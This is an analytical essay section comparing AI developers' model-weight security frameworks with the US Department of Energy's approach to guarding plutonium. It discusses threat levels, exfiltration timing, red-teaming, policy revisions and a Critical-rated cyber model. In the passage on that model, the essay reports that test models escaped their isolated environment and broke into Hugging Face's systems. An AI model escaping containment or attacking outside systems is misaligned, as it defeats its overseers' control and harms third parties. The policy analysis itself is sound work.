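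Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also allows the company to go ahead without the recommended security level if it judges its security adequate. One acceptable reason is that its security matches or exceeds that of similarly capable models. If every developer relied on that reason, they could all stay below the recommended level.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out both recommendations for the whole industry and Anthropic's own plans. For models that could replace the few experts able to develop new chemical or biological weapons, it recommends that the industry adopt security roughly equal to SL4. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3, one of its earlier standards, which does not cover the most sophisticated insiders. For models that could fully automate AI research, the policy again recommends about SL4 across the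 industry, along with controls on insiders up to and including the chief executive. Anthropic's own plans for these models include ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical, and does not assign a RAND level to either. Reaching High triggers controls such as strict limits on access, layered defences and outside audits. At Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

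Governments have mostly left these choices to the companies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, issued in May 2026, is both the safety framework that California law requires and the company's public summary under the European Union's code of practice for AI. OpenAI wrote the capability tiers itself, including three for cyberattacks, but the framework lists the same protections for unreleased weights at every tier, such as encryption and approval by several people.

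Outsiders can still hold a company to a published framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported a watchdog's allegation that OpenAI had broken its own commitments, and so possibly the law, when it released a coding model. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, asked governments to require developers to secure the systems they control.

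### DOE's five steps applied to weights

DOE sorts plutonium by weighing it and identifying its form. AI developers have to use tests to infer what a model can do, and the model may do better later if someone finds a better way to use it. OpenAI therefore treats each round of testing as a lower bound on capability. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. DOE's roll-up rule applies similar caution to scattered lots of material.

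The next step is to choose which attacker to defend against. The developers' policies generally assume a stronger attacker for a more capable model, which resembles the graded threat approach. Critics of that approach objected that greater potential harm does not in itself attract more attackers. Grading is probably easier to justify for weights than it was for plutonium at sites where intruders could cause a nuclear explosion, because a state has good reason to spend more on stealing a model that would speed up its weapons research than on stealing a weaker one.

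Anthropic would also calibrate security to the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime, and says parties inside the regime need not count as threats to each other's weights. A treaty could therefore lower the required security without any change in a state's ability to steal weights. That is reasonable if inspectors can verify that the parties are complying.

The three protection strategies apply only partly to model weights. Containment, in which guards stop thieves on the way out, has a counterpart while the file is still being transferred. A hypothetical model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, would take up two terabytes. A one-gigabit-per-second connection would transfer the file in about four and a half hours. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to ten megabits per second, the transfer takes more than 18 days, which gives staff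 far longer to notice. The limit delays intruders as a physical barrier would, but it doesn't stop someone from walking out with a disk.

Some attackers would not need to remove the weights, because they could run the model on the developer's own computers or secretly alter it there. A plan to catch them leaving would fail, as it would against someone setting off an improvised nuclear device on site, so the developer has to deny them access. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include unauthorised modification among the dangers their security should address.

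Developers test their security with penetration tests and red teams, which are groups that try to break in with the company's permission. These tests resemble force-on-force exercises, except that DOE specifies the attacker the mock force must play. OpenAI requires regular tests and independent audits for models at the High threshold but does not say how strong the simulated attacker must be. Without that requirement, a company could pass every test and still not know whether it would stop an attack by a state.

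The last step is to accept whatever risk remains. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes that decision on the advice of an internal safety group, and the board can reverse it. Under DOE's 2011 rules, only the Secretary could let a high-risk facility keep operating. Both decisions reach the top of the organisation, but DOE's Secretary doesn't earn revenue from the facility. Anthropic publishes risk reports and aims to have outsiders review them. Since April 2026, a trust that helps oversee the company has had the power to approve its choice of reviewers.

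### A model that reached the highest threshold

In the summer of 2026, Astra became the first model that OpenAI placed at its Critical level for cyberattacks. A model meets that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

OpenAI was already tightening security when it tested Astra, and its response to Astra added to those measures. In July, other OpenAI models running with reduced safeguards in a cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks afterwards.

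| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI concluded or did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical capability; began adding encryption and other protection for weights; paused work on Astra that did not meet the new controls |
| 18 August | Reported that much of this work was still paused and its largest planned training run was on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large training run |
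| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra |

The evidence grew stronger over those weeks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) relied on preliminary tests and expert assessments. By the time of OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), experts had watched the model find unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and combine them into an attack that took control of the underlying computer. By taking a cautious first step, OpenAI had therefore protected the weights for more than three weeks before it was sure they needed that protection.

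OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the controls caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored.

Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on how strictly one reads it. The framework called for a halt until OpenAI had specified a Critical standard. OpenAI announced new controls at once and stopped only the work that did not meet them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that the company paused non-compliant work until staff could bring it into line. This partial halt satisfies the rule if the August controls were the missing standard. On a stricter reading, all development should have stopped until the company had written the standard and checked that it was good enough.

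OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August it said the revision was still to come, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was under way. In its announcements of 1 and 3 September, OpenAI judged Astra under the existing framework and did not mention a new one.

DOE's sites missed a standard that the department had set years earlier. OpenAI largely avoided that problem by not writing its highest standard until it had a model that needed it. Waiting let the company design controls for a real model using recent evidence, but it also meant that the people deciding which controls were sufficient already had a valuable product waiting. OpenAI had already listed encryption among its protections for unreleased weights in May, and it published few details of what it added in August, so outsiders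 cannot judge how much the weights' protection improved.

### When developers changed the requirement

Anthropic's change to its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025 is the closest parallel to planning for a smaller attacker. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3.

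Anthropic (2026) called this a minor revision in its list of policy updates, which gave no reason for it. The change made the standard easier to meet without improving defences, and its timing raises the same suspicion that POGO had about DOE in 2008. The timing does not show that Anthropic would have failed to meet the earlier standard. The company's published plans for ASL-3 included an insider threat programme and a rule that no one could access the weights alone, and it could keep those measures while no longer promising that they would stop the most skilled insiders.

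Anthropic's testing schedule is a clearer case of a company changing a rule after failing to meet it. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of capability tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushed tests gave worse results. The lapse was small, but the tests determine when a model needs stronger security, so with a longer interval a dangerous ability could go unnoticed for longer.

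The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* separated what the company plans to do alone from what it thinks the industry should do. It explains that the original policy consisted of "if-then" commitments to introduce stricter safeguards, including against the theft of weights, if a model passed a threshold. Anthropic had promised to reduce its own risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Its reason for the change was that if careful developers stopped to build defences while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, though it acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

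The argument is sound, but it applies less well to weight security than to a pause in development. Better security makes a company's weights harder to steal even if its competitors do nothing. The benefit is smaller if thieves can steal an equally capable model elsewhere, just as guarding American uranium achieves less if terrorists can get it abroad. Some benefit remains unless a comparable model is already easy to get.

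In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, judged it better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow. GovAI also worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. In DOE's terms, Anthropic kept the larger attacker in its written policy and disclosed that it might not be ready for it. That gives the public more information than a quiet change to the assumed attacker would, although a recommendation is not binding.

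OpenAI has a rule for lowering its requirements openly. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, but it must first confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. DOE had no public rule of this kind in 2005 or 2008. Developers can also raise their requirements, as Google DeepMind did when it moved to Security Level 2+.

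### Where weights differ from plutonium

DOE's accounting is meant to detect missing plutonium, but copying a model's weights leaves the original file untouched, so the developer may never discover the theft. Recovering one copy achieves nothing if there are others. NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, noted that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which gives legal demands for removal some chance of working, but a state running a stolen model in its own data centre could ignore them.

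Stolen weights lose value as other developers catch up, whereas plutonium stays dangerous for thousands of years. A developer may therefore need to protect a model for only a few years, but it needs that protection as soon as the model exists. DOE's practice of giving sites several years to comply would not work for model weights.

A company also keeps copies of the same weights in several data centres to serve its customers. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, but that this would probably become less common. If, for illustration, each location had an independent 1 percent chance of a theft in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 5 percent with five locations and about 18 percent with 20. DOE could reduce its risk by moving material to fewer sites. An AI company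 can take weights off laptops, but it cannot serve millions of customers from a single site.

A model's category can also change after release. A new published technique does not turn plutonium oxide into metal, but a model can gain abilities when users give it better tools. A developer that runs the model itself can then add safeguards and tighten security, but one that has published the weights cannot move the copies into a higher tier.

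The hardest difference to account for is that AI can make attackers more capable. RAND's classes depend on attackers' skill and resources, and models can supply much of the skill. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI to increasingly empower attackers with fewer resources. OpenAI's tests of Astra support this. OpenAI reported that the model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have been trained on material about those flaws, the company built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra succeeded far more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol while producing much less output, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

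A high score on such tests does not prove that a model could rob a well-defended company. The results also reflect the wider access that OpenAI planned for defensive work, not the default version, though a thief with the weights could try to remove the default limits. Even so, the results suggest that classing attackers by money and staff is unreliable. Defences that could stop a criminal gang last year may not stop the same gang once it has a stolen copy of such a model.

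Automated attacks could also make testing cheaper. If each simulated attack cost $200, an invented figure, a developer could run 100 of them on its own network for $20,000. If the attacks were independent and the defences had an 80 percent chance of stopping each one, they would stop 90 or more less than 1 percent of the time. A test that size could therefore expose a weakness that ten exercises would often miss. Real runs are not fully independent, because copies of one model tend to overlook the same things. Simulated attacks also cannot include bribing an employee. OpenAI is investing in continuous automated tests and expects models to do most of its security work soon.

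Developers would still have to update their assumptions about the attacker much faster than DOE did. DOE took almost three years to add a drone scenario to its threat policy. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, and about seven months later it confirmed Astra as Critical. OpenAI's framework calls for a review at least once a year.
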